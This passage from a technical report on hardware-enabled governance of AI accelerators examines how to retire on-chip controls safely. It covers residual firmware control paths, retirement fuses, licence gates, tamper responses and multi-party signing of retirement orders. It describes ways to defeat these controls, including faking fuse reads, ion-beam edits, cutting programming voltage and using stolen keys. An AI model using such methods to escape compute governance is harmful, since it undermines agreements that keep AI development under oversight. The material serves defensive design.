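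But signing firmware doesn't install it. Gu and colleagues show that the driver loads the GSP's firmware from the server's memory, and that Nvidia typically distributes this firmware with the driver. The owner controls the server, so they can keep the old driver and its firmware. If that firmware contains no licence check, the accelerator will keep running. This is much better for the owner than a licence gate, which stops the chip if the owner refuses every message. After retirement, a new restriction in the GSP's firmware takes effect only if the owner, or an intruder on the owner's server, installs it.

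Owners usually have good reasons to install updates, though. New drivers fix security flaws and support new software, and a maker could put a fix and a restriction in the same package. Returning to the earlier version may then be difficult. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that a Hopper system running firmware 1.8.0 or later with Secure AI has no supported way to return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. It doesn't specify whether fuses enforce this. The maker therefore keeps some power over a retired accelerator, and that power grows with the owner's need for updates.

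### Intel's Management Engine

The Management Engine (ME) is a microcontroller in the chipset of Intel PCs. The chipset carries almost all the traffic between the main processor and other devices, so the ME can reach almost all the data on the computer. Its firmware is proprietary and signed, and many owners don't want it.

Intel has used the ME as a remote off-switch. *Intel ME myths and reality*, a set of slides from the 2017 hacker conference 34C3, describes Intel's Anti-Theft service, which could lock a stolen PC with a "poison pill" message. The owner had to enrol the PC and pay for a subscription, and the ME accepted only messages that Intel had signed. Some models could receive them through a 3G modem. Intel closed the service in 2015 and removed its module from newer firmware. The ME remained and still accepted Intel's signed firmware, so Intel could presumably have added a similar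 function later.

In August 2017, researchers at the security company Positive Technologies announced an undocumented way to turn off most of Intel's Management Engine (ME), as The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) reported. The method uses a single setting called the HAP bit, named after the High Assurance Platform, a security framework from the US National Security Agency. Intel replied that it had added the setting at the request of equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the HAP programme. It said it had tested the setting only to a limited extent and did not officially support it.

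Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* traces what still happens when a PC starts with the HAP bit set to 1:

1. Code in read-only memory checks the firmware's signature and loads a module called RBE from flash memory.
2. RBE checks the ME's kernel, a system library (SYSLIB) and a module called BUP, then starts the kernel.
3. The kernel starts BUP, which sets up the clocks and power management and waits for the main processor and its memory to be ready.
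4. BUP enters a loop, which it leaves only when the computer restarts or shuts down.

Without the HAP bit, BUP would start the ME's main programs at the fourth step instead. Setting the bit therefore turns off those programs, and the ME no longer responds to the operating system. But the read-only code, RBE, the kernel, SYSLIB and BUP still run at every start, and the HAP bit does not protect against flaws in them. For this reason, Pearson (2017) objected to the word "disabled" in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a message to a mailing list for firmware developers. He called the ME limited and warned that attackers could still exploit the remaining parts.

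Researchers at Positive Technologies are "quite sure" that the ME cannot leave this mode by itself, because they found no code that would let it. But they couldn't read the actual read-only memory and relied on a pre-release module that they believe is practically the same. The bit also changes a setting in Boot Guard, Intel's start-up protection, and they couldn't find out what that setting controls.

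The HAP bit is stored in flash memory, so anyone who can write to that memory can clear it. A fuse would remove this weakness, but the early code would still run. If an accelerator's designers made the guarantee processor part of start-up, a retirement fuse could leave similar early code running, still signed by the same company.

Other settings with similar names are weaker still. Dasharo, a firmware project, explains that the "Disable ME" option on some PCs usually just sends the ME a message telling it to turn off. The ME stays off until another message turns it back on, and the option works only if the ME's firmware is intact.

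Some owners have tried to delete the firmware. That was possible until about 2008, according to the documentation of *me_cleaner*, a tool for removing as much of it as possible. Later PCs without valid ME firmware switch off after 30 minutes, which the tool's developers think was probably meant to support the anti-theft feature. Positive Technologies found that newer chipsets cannot start at all without valid firmware. Owners could shrink earlier versions to 90 kilobytes, but version 11 only to 650. Removing modules can also cause faults elsewhere. coreboot's *ME Cleaner* reports malfunctioning security chips and random shutdowns on some PCs with stripped firmware.

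Intel's chipset depends on the Management Engine to start the main processor and manage its power, so nobody could remove it completely without making the computer unusable. The designers of a guarantee processor could avoid this dependence by giving it no task that the accelerator needs after retirement.

### A hidden function in the iPhone

An owner can close only the control paths that somebody has found. In December 2023, researchers at the security company Kaspersky described an attack on iPhones, including those of its own staff, that used a hardware function missing from public documentation. *Operation Triangulation* explains that the attack began with an invisible message, required no action from the phone's user, and combined four previously unknown flaws. One flaw involved registers that the phone's own firmware did not use, and it let the attackers bypass a memory protection built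 into the hardware.

Kaspersky's researchers think engineers probably created the function for debugging or testing and that it then stayed enabled for some reason. They could not explain how the attackers learned of it. Unlike the attacks on the RP2350, this attack needed no physical access, although the attackers first had to exploit other flaws in the phone's software. A former authority that could get software onto the servers could use a function like this without access to the data centre.

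After Kaspersky reported the problem, Apple dealt with it through updates (Kaspersky, 2023). Software was therefore enough to protect phones people already owned, without any change to the hardware.

Nobody has reported a comparable function in an AI accelerator, but much of the H100's hardware is undocumented too. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that tried to read the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space in about 4.2 million reads of four bytes each. In the normal mode, about 330,000 locations (7.94 per cent) returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, a hardware firewall hid all but 1,042 of them. A zero could mean that a register was protected or that none existed there. The researchers did not show that any of the 1,042 is dangerous, but they asked Nvidia to explain what these registers do and why they have to stay accessible.

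### Could the owner take over the signing power?

Several changes to the chip could take away or limit the maker's power to sign firmware. No one has published a test of these changes on an AI accelerator, so the drawbacks below are inferred from how signed firmware works.

The most direct change would give the owner a signing key. When the retirement fuse burned, the chip would stop accepting the maker's key and start accepting the owner's, which would be stored in a slot in OTP memory. The slot would have to stay disabled until then, because an owner with a valid key could sign firmware that ignored the controller during the agreement. Designers would need to build this into the chip from the start, since the code that makes the first signature check is read-only.

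The owner would then be responsible for security patches, probably without the source code needed to write them. The owner could re-sign the maker's patches, but would have to trust them or examine them first. If the owner lost the signing key, 10,000 accelerators could never receive another update. A thief with the key could sign firmware for all of them. Customers who trust an accelerator because Nvidia vouches for its firmware would have to trust the owner instead.

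A less drastic option would be to require both the maker and the owner to sign each update. The maker couldn't add a restriction alone, and the owner would still receive patches and could refuse any of them. This would not help much if the maker put a restriction into an urgent patch and offered no other version. Updates would also end if the maker went out of business.

The owner could also freeze the firmware, so that the chip accepts only the exact versions it already has. An anti-rollback counter can't do this, even when all its bits are burnt, because the chipmaker can sign new firmware with the highest version number. Nvidia's *Bootloader Ratcheting* describes chips with two sets of such fuses, one that Nvidia burns in the factory and one for the customer, the manufacturer using the chip. The chip adds the two counts, so the customer can help decide which old versions it rejects, but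 not which new ones it accepts.

A real freeze would store a fingerprint of each piece of firmware in OTP memory and reject any firmware that didn't match. The FSP already uses 384-bit fingerprints. If 40 cores each needed one, they would take 15,360 bits, which would fit in the 16-kilobit antifuse array that Chou and colleagues built in a 5-nanometre process. A single fingerprint of a list covering all the firmware would take only 384 bits.

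The main drawback of freezing is the loss of security patches. Positive Technologies mentions a flaw from 2017, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in a remote-management feature that runs on the ME. A frozen ME with that feature would have kept the flaw permanently. Gu and colleagues stress that weaknesses in the AMD and Intel processors that protect confidential workloads need timely firmware updates. A freeze could close the maker's control path but leave an unpatched flaw that anyone who found it might exploit to take control of the accelerator.

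Freezing the firmware could also leave the owner with old software, because Nvidia supplies the GSP's firmware and the driver together, and newer drivers might not work with the frozen version. It would not stop someone from changing the FSP's stored settings unless the designers locked those too.

Publishing the firmware's source code would let the owner look for hidden restrictions. To confirm that the signed firmware came from that code, the owner would also need a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the same source gets identical firmware. These checks would reveal a new restriction in the firmware but not block it, and they couldn't reveal one in the hardware. For the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing an open design with scans of randomly selected chips. That is realistic for a small, simple processor, but a whole accelerator is far larger,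 and its maker treats most of the design as a trade secret.

Requiring two signatures and publishing the source code would work best together. The owner could read each change, rebuild the firmware and sign it only if the two versions matched. This would preserve patches and make it hard for the maker to add a restriction unnoticed. The owner cannot arrange this alone, because Nvidia or another maker would have to redesign the start-up check and publish code it now keeps closed. Without the maker's cooperation, an owner could keep a trusted driver and isolate the servers from outside networks, but would have to accept more unpatched flaws each year.

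### The remaining paths and how to close them

Most of the powers in this table are inferred from what each component can access, and nobody is known to have used them against a retired accelerator.

| Remaining path | What it could do | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| GSP and other on-chip processors | Restrict, monitor or disable | Two signatures with published source, or frozen firmware |
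| FSP and its stored settings | Restrict or disable | The same, plus a lock on the settings |
| Host driver | Restrict or monitor | A trusted version that the owner keeps or builds from source |
| Network card | Monitor, or restrict work across several servers | Replacing the card, or blocking its access to accelerator memory and encrypting its traffic |
| Board management controller | Monitor power use, change settings or switch off the server | Replacing the module, or isolating its network |
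| Repair tools and debug credentials | Restrict, monitor or disable | Permanently closing every debug route and blocking further burns, at the cost of repairs |
| Identity key | Identify the chip, or lead customers to reject it | An independent checking service, or destroying the key and losing attestation |
| Undocumented hardware | Unknown, possibly all three | Independent review of the full design, with patches for what it misses |
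| Tamper sensors | Disable | Retiring them together with the controller |

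## Can the governance enclosure be retired without disabling the accelerator?

Even if a burn closed every residual control path, it would fail if it also stopped the accelerator. A licence gate would probably cause this, because it fails closed. It blocks the accelerator when no licences arrive, whether the controller has been retired or sabotaged.

In logical terms, an ordinary gate follows the rule

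run = L

where L is 1 while the accelerator has a valid licence and 0 otherwise. A retirement fuse would change the rule to

run = L OR R

where R becomes 1 when someone burns the fuse. With R at 1, the accelerator runs whether or not anyone issues licences, which is what the data centre wants once the agreement has ended. Before then, R is the very bypass that the gate was built to exclude. An owner who can make R read as 1 no longer needs to forge a licence, so the gate is only as secure as the weaker of its two inputs. R is probably the weaker one. Forging a sound digital signature is practically impossible, whereas a contestant made the RP2350 misread its fuses within five months of its launch.

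Without R, the chips would still depend on the authority's licence keys. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) lists destroying such keys as an attack that would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

The conflict arises only if the guarantee processor enforces rules. If it only reports on past use, burning the fuse ends the reports and the accelerator keeps working. The parties might also accept an R that is imperfect. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, and need not be absolutely tamper-proof. By that standard, a forged burn is less of a threat because it leaves a permanent mark for inspectors to find. Inspectors would need another way to catch a faked reading, which leaves no mark.

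### A separate processor with an enable line

In the simplest design, a guarantee processor sits beside the accelerator and connects to it through an enable line, a wire whose signal lets the accelerator run. The processor turns the signal on when it has a valid licence. If the processor is missing, the signal is off and the accelerator can't run.

This design can be retired only if the accelerator has a small circuit that treats the signal as permanently on once the fuse is burnt. Both the fuse and this circuit belong on the accelerator's own die. If they were inside the guarantee processor, that processor would have to stay powered to keep sending the signal, and the accelerator would stop if the processor broke. If they were on the circuit board, an owner could imitate a burnt fuse with a piece of wire. Petrie and Aarne point out that signals are much harder to modify if they never leave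 the chip.

The fuse also has to override the final decision rather than an earlier step. Petrie and Aarne suggest guarding against a hidden backdoor by using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which run the same instructions and settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote. If a retirement fuse merely switched all three off, no vote could pass and the accelerator would stay blocked.

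Each time a retired accelerator starts, R is 0 for a short period until the chip has read its fuses. If the accelerator checks for a licence during this period, it might find neither a licence nor a burnt fuse, and shut down at every start. To avoid this, it could wait for a signal like the one OpenTitan uses for a similar gap, which comes on only when the lifecycle controller has read a valid state and its other outputs are reliable.

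The accelerator may need more from its enclosure than the enable line. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that derives a secret key from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes those properties and destroys the key. The key could decrypt firmware that the accelerator needs to run, creating the same kind of dependence that stopped PC owners from removing Intel's Management Engine. Before the enclosure was retired, someone would have to give the accelerator a copy of the firmware that works without the key.

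Once the first accelerator is retired, that copy could be used to unlock every accelerator of the same model still under an agreement. Petrie and Aarne warn that an adversary would need to obtain working firmware only once to unlock all of its devices. They also mention tuned coefficients as data the key could protect. If these differed for each chip, releasing one set would unlock only one accelerator.

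### An interlock on the data path

For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component on the accelerator's main data path. All data and instructions entering the accelerator pass through it, so the guarantee processor can monitor or block them without trusting the accelerator's internal workings. Switching off the interlock would cut the accelerator off from the rest of the data centre, so retiring it requires another route for the data as well as a permanent "allowed" signal.

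One solution is a bypass lane, with a switch that sends data around the interlock once the fuse is burnt. The lane would have to carry all the traffic that normally passes through the interlock, which depends on where the interlock sits. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over the PCIe connection towards the wider network. A bypass beside the memory would carry more than 20 times as much data as one on the PCIe connection. It would also run through the most crowded part of the package, where extra distance slows memory access. Until the fuse is burnt, any bypass would also weaken the chip's security, which depends on there being only one way in.

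Alternatively, the fuse could put the interlock into a pass-through mode, in which it forwards all data without checking it. This needs no second lane, but the interlock could still read all the data, and the accelerator would stop if the interlock failed.

A better layout would separate the simple parts of the interlock from the guarantee processor. In the version Petrie and Aarne consider ideal, the guarantee processor has direct access to a buffer on the data path and controls the encryption hardware, while other circuits handle the rest of the data movement. A retirement fuse could then cut the processor's connections to the buffer and the encryption hardware. Data would keep flowing through the same buffer, so the chip would not need a bypass lane. The remaining circuits would be simple enough for the owner to inspect.

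The encryption hardware would still need keys after the guarantee processors are switched off. In the Petrie and Aarne protocol for setting up a cluster, each guarantee processor generates a random session key for the data its accelerator sends and passes the key in encrypted form to the approved recipients. With the processors off, either the owner's driver would have to generate and distribute the keys, or the fuse would have to switch encryption off too.

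If a data centre retired such a cluster one accelerator at a time, the retired accelerators could no longer communicate with the rest. A retired accelerator would have no key to read its neighbours' traffic, and they would have no approved key to read its traffic. Petrie and Aarne note that network switches that perform calculations on the data passing through them would also have to be flexHEG devices. The data centre would therefore need to decrypt any stored models that only the old keys can open, then shut down the whole cluster and retire its accelerators and switches together.

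Retirement would be much easier if the interlock were a modified network card, because the owner could replace it with an ordinary one. But an owner could do the same to escape an agreement, so a secure design would have to seal the card and the accelerator inside one tamper-responsive enclosure. The retirement fuse would then only need to disarm the enclosure permanently, after which the owner could open it and replace the card.

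### Thousands of independent gates

Petrie, who co-wrote both flexHEG reports, has proposed a design that relies on no single component. It spreads thousands of small licence gates, which he calls security blocks, across the accelerator. Each gate checks its own licences and controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right.

When the chip powers on, every gate starts with a usage allowance of zero. The gate generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner forwards to the authority. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it. If the signature is valid, the gate adds a set amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it permits. It blocks its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence.

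The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a gate. Petrie estimates that a complete gate needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand gates would therefore need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

An authority couldn't retire these chips by issuing one enormous final licence, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Nobody could replace the authority's key with the owner's either, because Petrie wires the public keys into the circuit itself to reduce the risk that somebody sets them wrongly after manufacture. The authority could publish its private key instead, but that has drawbacks too.

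A single retirement fuse connected to all 10,000 gates would be cheap and easy to check, but it would remove the design's main benefit, which is that an attacker has to alter every gate. Suppose an attacker uses a focused ion beam to alter one gate at a time, and each alteration has a 99.9 per cent chance of working without damaging the chip. The chance that all 10,000 work is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With a central fuse, the attacker needs to alter only the wire that carries the fuse's signal, which has a 99.9 per cent chance of working.

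Ansari similarly describes scattered gates as redundant but exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them, and a guarantee processor in an enclosure as easier to protect physically but a single point of failure. Scattered gates with a central fuse would be exposed and also have a single point of failure.

Each gate therefore needs its own retirement bits and must itself check the signature on the retirement command. Otherwise an attacker could take over the circuit that relays the command. The extra logic would be small because the gate already contains a signature checker. Supplying every gate with a programming voltage is harder. One of Petrie's variants already needs this, because its gates burn an antifuse for each licence they use, and he expects several gates to share a charge pump. He also warns that an attacker might disable the voltage source.

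That variant has a limited life even without a retirement fuse. Petrie calculates that 2,000 antifuse bits are enough for daily licences over five years. Once the gate had used all its bits, it could presumably accept no more licences, so the chip would stop working after about five and a half years unless someone had retired the gate first.

Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of gate so that one flaw can't unlock the whole chip. Some would use signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, some would use secret keys shared with the authority, and some would use no cryptography. Retirement would have to work for every kind, because the chip would still need licences if the designers left retirement bits out of just one.

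### How many chips would stay locked?

Giving every gate its own bit protects the agreement, but it also means retirement can fail at any of 10,000 gates. Petrie wants every path through the chip to pass several gates, and notes that one broken part makes the whole computation faulty. A single gate that failed to open could therefore make the accelerator unusable.

If each bit has a chance p of failing to burn, and the failures are independent, the share of chips with at least one closed gate among N is

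1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to N × p when that product is small. To illustrate, take 10,000 gates and a failure chance of one in a million per bit. About 1 per cent of chips would keep at least one closed gate. That is roughly 10,000 in a million chips, or 100 of the data centre's 10,000 accelerators.

The result depends heavily on p. If p is one in a thousand, the highest value consistent with the published results for Intel 4, only about 1 chip in 22,000 would open completely. The same calculation showed that the ion-beam attack was hopeless, but here the low odds are a problem for the people who want to release the chip.

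Designers could give each gate three bits and open it when at least two read as burnt. The gate then stays closed only if two or three bits fail, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

With p at one in a million, this is 3 in a trillion per gate. Across 10,000 gates and a million chips, the expected number of chips with a closed gate falls to 0.03. Other voting rules are possible:

| Bits per gate | Gate opens if | Chips with a closed gate, per million | False bits needed to open a gate |
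|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bit is burnt | About 10,000 | 1 |
| 3 | Any bit is burnt | 0.00000001 | 1 |
| 3 | Two bits are burnt | 0.03 | 2 |
| 3 | All bits are burnt | About 30,000 | 3 |

Opening the gate when any one bit is burned gives the most reliable release, but a single accidental burn or misread would then open it early. Requiring two burned bits out of three is a reasonable compromise because one wrong bit can neither open the gate nor keep it closed.

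The figure of 0.03 assumes that the three bits fail independently, and they may not. Suppose one charge pump supplies the programming voltage for all the bits on a chip, and in one chip in 100,000 its output is too low throughout the burn. All three bits in each gate then burn weakly, and voting can't help. Ten chips in a million would fail for this reason alone, more than 300 times the calculated number.

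Separate pumps would reduce the risk, although they might still share the supply that feeds them. Burning the bits in three passes, one bit per gate in each pass, with a margin read between passes, would also help. If the first pass burned the bits weakly, the operators could stop and repair the supply while every gate still had two unburned bits. The chip would have to spread out the burns anyway, because burning 30,000 eFuses at once, at 10 milliamperes each, would take 300 amperes. Burning them one after another, at 20 microseconds each, would take only 0.6 seconds.

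### Disarming the tamper response first

Retirement might trigger an enclosure designed to destroy its accelerator when someone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne list possible sensors for sudden voltage changes, lasers, radiation, temperature and its rate of change. Retirement involves a high programming voltage, a processor losing its power or clock, and at least one restart. The sensors must already tolerate ordinary restarts, but each accelerator is retired only once, so its operators can't test beforehand how its own sensors will react.

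A chip's internal checks can raise the same kind of false alarm. OpenTitan suspends its background comparison of registers and fuses while changing the lifecycle state, because the two can differ briefly while the fuses are being burned.

The sensors' backup battery is another danger if the tamper response stays active after retirement. Designers who follow the fail-closed principle might make the response fire shortly before the battery runs out, since an attacker could otherwise wait until the sensors lost power. A retired enclosure that nobody maintained would then destroy its accelerator when the battery ran low.

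What disarming involves depends on how the enclosure would destroy the chip:

- **Capacitors:** The circuit has to drain them safely through a resistor, then stop them from recharging.
- **Destruction fuses:** Cutting off their programming voltage prevents a deliberate burn. But the accelerator would still depend on the pattern of these bits, so misreading one of them could still stop it.
- **Nanothermite:** The circuit can disconnect the igniter, but the reactive material stays on the chip.
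- **Erasing start-up code:** Petrie and colleagues suggest this as a makeshift method for early systems. It is the least dangerous to retire, because the owner might be able to restore the code from a copy.

Adding an off-switch weakens the tamper response, because the disarming signal needs a connection to a circuit that the flexHEG design keeps isolated. That connection should be able to disarm the response but never trigger it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger destruction independently. Putting one switch between those sensors and the destructive element would create a single point of failure, like a central fuse for the gates. Separate switches would be safer before retirement, but if even one failed at retirement, the accelerator could remain at risk.

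Disarming the enclosure before the burn also leaves a period in which the accelerator is still under control but its enclosure no longer protects it. An owner could then cut the power and open the package. This would gain little extra computing power, since the parties have already agreed to release that accelerator, but the owner might extract the guarantee processor's signing key and sign false certificates with it. The processor should therefore erase its private keys before anyone disarms the enclosure.

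### A burn sequence that survives a power cut

A retirement procedure has to leave the accelerator usable even if the procedure stops halfway. No one has published such a procedure for AI chips. The one below combines the three designs' requirements with steps OpenTitan uses for its lifecycle changes.

| Step | What happens | If the power fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorise | The chip checks a signed retirement command made for it alone | No setting changes, but the parties may need a new command |
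| 2. Test the bypass | A register temporarily sets R to 1, and the accelerator runs without a licence | The register returns to 0 and the accelerator needs a licence again |
| 3. Disarm | The tamper circuit disconnects its trigger for a limited time | The circuit's battery keeps it disarmed until the time runs out, then it rearms |
| 4. Burn | The chip burns the tamper circuit's retirement bits, then those that open the gates | One bit may be weak and the rest intact, so the accelerator still needs licences |
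| 5. Read back | A margin read checks every new bit, and spares replace weak ones | Operators repeat the reading |
| 6. Restart | The chip switches off completely and loads the new values | The chip restarts once more |
| 7. Confirm | The accelerator does real work without a licence | Operators repeat the test |
| 8. Lock | The chip burns bits that block any further burning, including of destruction fuses | The accelerator works, but someone may still be able to burn fuses until operators finish the lock |

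The authority has to keep issuing licences until step 7 has succeeded. A gate opens if it has either a burnt fuse or a valid licence, so an incomplete burn permanently disables the accelerator only if the authority has already closed. In Petrie's design, a power cut halfway through step 4 might leave 5,000 gates open and 5,000 still needing licences. The chip would keep working as long as it received them, but an attacker would have only half as many gates to defeat.

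This depends on treating an unfinished code as "not yet retired". OpenTitan would instead treat it as invalid and stop the processor from running any software, so a power cut partway through a lifecycle change could leave the chip permanently unusable. That may be acceptable for a security chip, whose designers would rather lose it than let someone unlock it, but it would be a poor choice for an expensive accelerator that everyone wants to keep.

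The test in step 2 comes before the burn so that the accelerators don't end up like the phones that anti-rollback protection made unusable. The test can't show whether the fuses will burn properly, so the chip should first burn a spare bit that controls nothing. This would reveal a dead charge pump before it could damage an important bit. The test temporarily releases the chip from control, so the authorisation comes first and the register should clear itself after a few minutes.

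The order of the burns in step 4 determines what a power cut puts at risk. If the chip opened the gates first, a power cut could leave a retired accelerator with a live tamper response. If it burned the tamper circuit's bits first, a power cut could leave a working controller in an unprotected enclosure. The second outcome is better for parties that have already agreed to the release, because inspectors can guard an enclosure for a few hours but can't restore a destroyed chip. The temporary disarming from step 3 has to last until the restart, because the new fuse values may take effect only then.

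OpenTitan also warns that fuses need a stable clock to burn reliably. It lets test chips switch to an external clock for this, but not production chips. An accelerator in a data centre would probably have to rely on its own clock too, so the manufacturer would need to check that the clock is still accurate enough after years of use.

OpenTitan has close equivalents of the checks in steps 5 and 6. It reads new values back as it burns them, and if the burn fails, it records an error and raises an alert. Whether or not the change succeeds, it then switches off the controller's outputs and makes the whole system inactive until the next restart. An accelerator that did the same would be out of service from the burn until the restart, so operators would have to move its work elsewhere first.

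Petrie's design makes step 7 quick. Every allowance is zero after a restart, so if the accelerator computes correctly without a licence, every gate that the work uses must be open. The test therefore has to use all parts of the chip. With a guarantee processor, an old licence might still be valid after the restart and hide a failed burn. The operators would have to erase that licence or wait for it to expire, which could take three months.

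Some of these steps need preparation in the factory. In OpenTitan, a change that requires a secret token is possible only if the manufacturer has already stored the token and locked that part of the memory. If a manufacturer forgot to do the same for a retirement command, the chip could never accept the command.

Interruptions are likely in a large data centre. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run by Meta on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 would have about five a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Burning a fuse takes less than a second, so few interruptions would occur during the burn itself. But the whole procedure, including tests and restarts, could take hours, so some accelerators would probably stop partway through.

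The data centre's operator could first retire the enclosures on a trial batch of 300 accelerators. If there were no failures, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about 1 per cent, which would still allow almost 100 failures among the remaining 9,700. The trial should include chips from different production lots and of different ages, because a weak charge pump or a badly made batch of fuses could affect many accelerators at once.

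## Who can burn the fuse, and who can stop it being burnt?

The burn sequence starts when a chip accepts a signed retirement order. Anyone who can sign that order can release the data centre's 10,000 accelerators, but a party able to withhold a signature may be able to keep them under control indefinitely.

It makes sense to let the owner burn the fuse if the guarantee processor only reports on past use, or if the owner chose the rules. But if the rules are meant to bind the owner, an owner who can burn the fuse alone can escape them at any time. Designers could make the chip refuse the owner's order for the first five years and accept it afterwards, but an owner who could set the chip's clock forward would then be able to burn the fuse early.

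The manufacturer already signs firmware and knows which chips it sold, but it earns more when customers replace old accelerators, which gives it a reason to delay. Its home government could also order it to sign or to refuse.

If a single government could authorise the burn, it could act quickly, but it could also demand something in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third flexHEG report, warn of a similar problem with licences that let one government restrict particular users' chips. If each government could instead release the chips on its own territory, any of them could leave the agreement overnight. Aarne and Petrie count preventing sudden exits among the most important advantages of enforcing rules in hardware.

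The flexHEG reports therefore pay most attention to joint control, in which at least k of n parties have to sign.

### From a firmware update to a retirement order

Petrie and Aarne set out the k-of-n procedure for firmware updates as a short program. The device stores the number k and a public key for each of the n authorised signers. When an update arrives, the program works as follows:

1. It calculates a fingerprint of the new firmware.
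2. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list, and repeat signatures from the same signer.
3. It checks each remaining signature against the fingerprint, using that signer's public key.
4. It accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures, and otherwise rejects it.

The number of approvals required can depend on how serious the decision is. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. Retirement is more drastic than either, so it would presumably need at least a supermajority.

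For retirement, the parties would sign a short order instead of firmware. The order has to name the chips, or it would release every accelerator of the same model. The parties could sign a single list of 10,000 serial numbers, and each chip would check that its own number was on it. The order also needs an expiry date. Otherwise, if the parties signed in March and their deal collapsed in April, an owner could still use the order years later.

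Any k parties could also sign an order in secret. Aarne and Petrie describe a related trick, in which a government claims that some of its chips have gone missing. An inspector could easily detect a burnt retirement fuse, but only on a chip they can find. It is also hard to prove that somebody did not sign something. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably take evidence from every device that holds the private key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that a gap in the numbers would point to a hidden order.

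### A promise that no update can change

FlexHEG updates can also change who must approve later updates. This is useful when a new state joins an agreement, but it undermines a promise of retirement. Suppose any three of five parties can retire the chips, and any three can also approve ordinary updates. Three parties could then approve an update that raises the number needed for retirement to five, lowers it to one, or deletes the code that passes the order to the fuse.

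Petrie and Aarne conclude that a commitment never to deploy certain updates requires logic that nobody can modify. The list of signers, the value of k and the code that checks the order would therefore have to be in read-only memory or in the circuit itself. But any flaw in this logic would last as long as the chip, and the parties couldn't replace a lost key. If three of the five signers lost their keys or ceased to exist, nobody could ever assemble the three required signatures. Spare key slots in OTP memory would let the remaining signers appoint successors, but those signers could also use the slots to outvote a reluctant party.

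Fixed logic ensures that a valid order will work, but not that anyone will sign one. For a stronger promise, the parties could sign the orders at the start of the agreement, date them ten years ahead and give them to the owner. A later government could not then withhold its signature, but it also could not withdraw the order if circumstances had changed.

### A wrongful burn

Stolen keys could release many chips at once. Petrie considers the same threat to licence keys and recommends requiring several independent signers, storing keys in tamper-resistant devices and using different keys for different batches of chips. If the 10,000 accelerators came in 20 equal batches with separate keys, stealing one batch's keys would release only 500 chips.

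A mistake could do as much damage as a theft. Someone preparing an order to retire 100 worn-out accelerators might attach the list of all 10,000, and every signature on the order would still be valid. The parties can fix a bad firmware update by signing a corrected version, but no patch can restore control after a fuse is wrongly burnt. They could still guard the buildings that house the accelerators, buy the accelerators back or destroy them. They might also ask the manufacturer to add restrictions through its own signed firmware, unless the retirement had closed that route too.

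For a week's delay to work as a safeguard, the chip would have to require a second set of signatures at the end of the week. A thief would then need to keep control of the keys for a week without anyone noticing, and the parties would have a week to spot a mistaken list. Letting any party cancel the order during the week would not be enough, because the owner controls the cables and could keep the cancellation from reaching the chip, just as an owner could block a remote stop command.

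A wrongful burn could also break up the agreement. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states, in which a state gains by breaking the agreement first if

U × (1 − c) × p > 1

Keeping the agreement has a value of 1, and winning an AI race has a value of U. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability c, and the first state to break the agreement wins the race with probability p. If U is 1.5 and c is 0.1, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if p is above 0.74. If U is 2 and c stays the same, the threshold falls to 0.56.

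Fast detection normally keeps p low because the other side can respond. But if one state used stolen keys to release its own chips, its rival's chips would still be under the cap, and p would rise. The model also assumes that losing the race is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic and that cheating could be more tempting in some cases under a better model.

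If one state cheated, its rival's quickest response would be to retire its own controllers. But if every party had a veto, the cheating state could block this by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie raise the same problem for rule changes, where a state that has secretly escaped the rules could refuse to sign and remain the only one free of them.

### A blocked burn

A party that doesn't object to retirement might still withhold its signature to extract a concession. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, all approvers have to sign a new set of rules, but a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current ones, so one approver can't threaten to let everyone's firmware expire. A similar provision would keep the data centre's accelerators running under the old cap if a burn were blocked, whereas they might otherwise stop altogether.

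Someone without a key could block a burn by changing the firmware that passes the order to the fuse, unless that code couldn't be changed. They could also cut off the programming voltage. Some Xbox 360 owners blocked burns this way, and Petrie warns that it would work on antifuses too. In Petrie's licence design, the owner would benefit from blocking a burn, because a gate that can't record a used licence might accept it again. With a retirement fuse, the saboteur would be someone who wanted the controls to stay, such as an employee or a maintenance contractor.

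Nobody can undo a wrongful burn, but the parties can retry one that was blocked. However, a party that has lost its key or never intends to sign can block the burn permanently. The number of required signatures could therefore fall over time, for example from four to three after five years and to two after ten. A party holding out for concessions would then lose leverage each time the number drops.

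### Choosing the number of signatures

Suppose that five outside parties hold keys. Each key has a 5 per cent chance of being in the wrong hands at some point during the agreement. When retirement is due, each party has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or being unable to sign. These figures are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the failures are independent. A wrongful burn becomes possible if thieves obtain at least k keys, and a burn is blocked if fewer than k parties sign:

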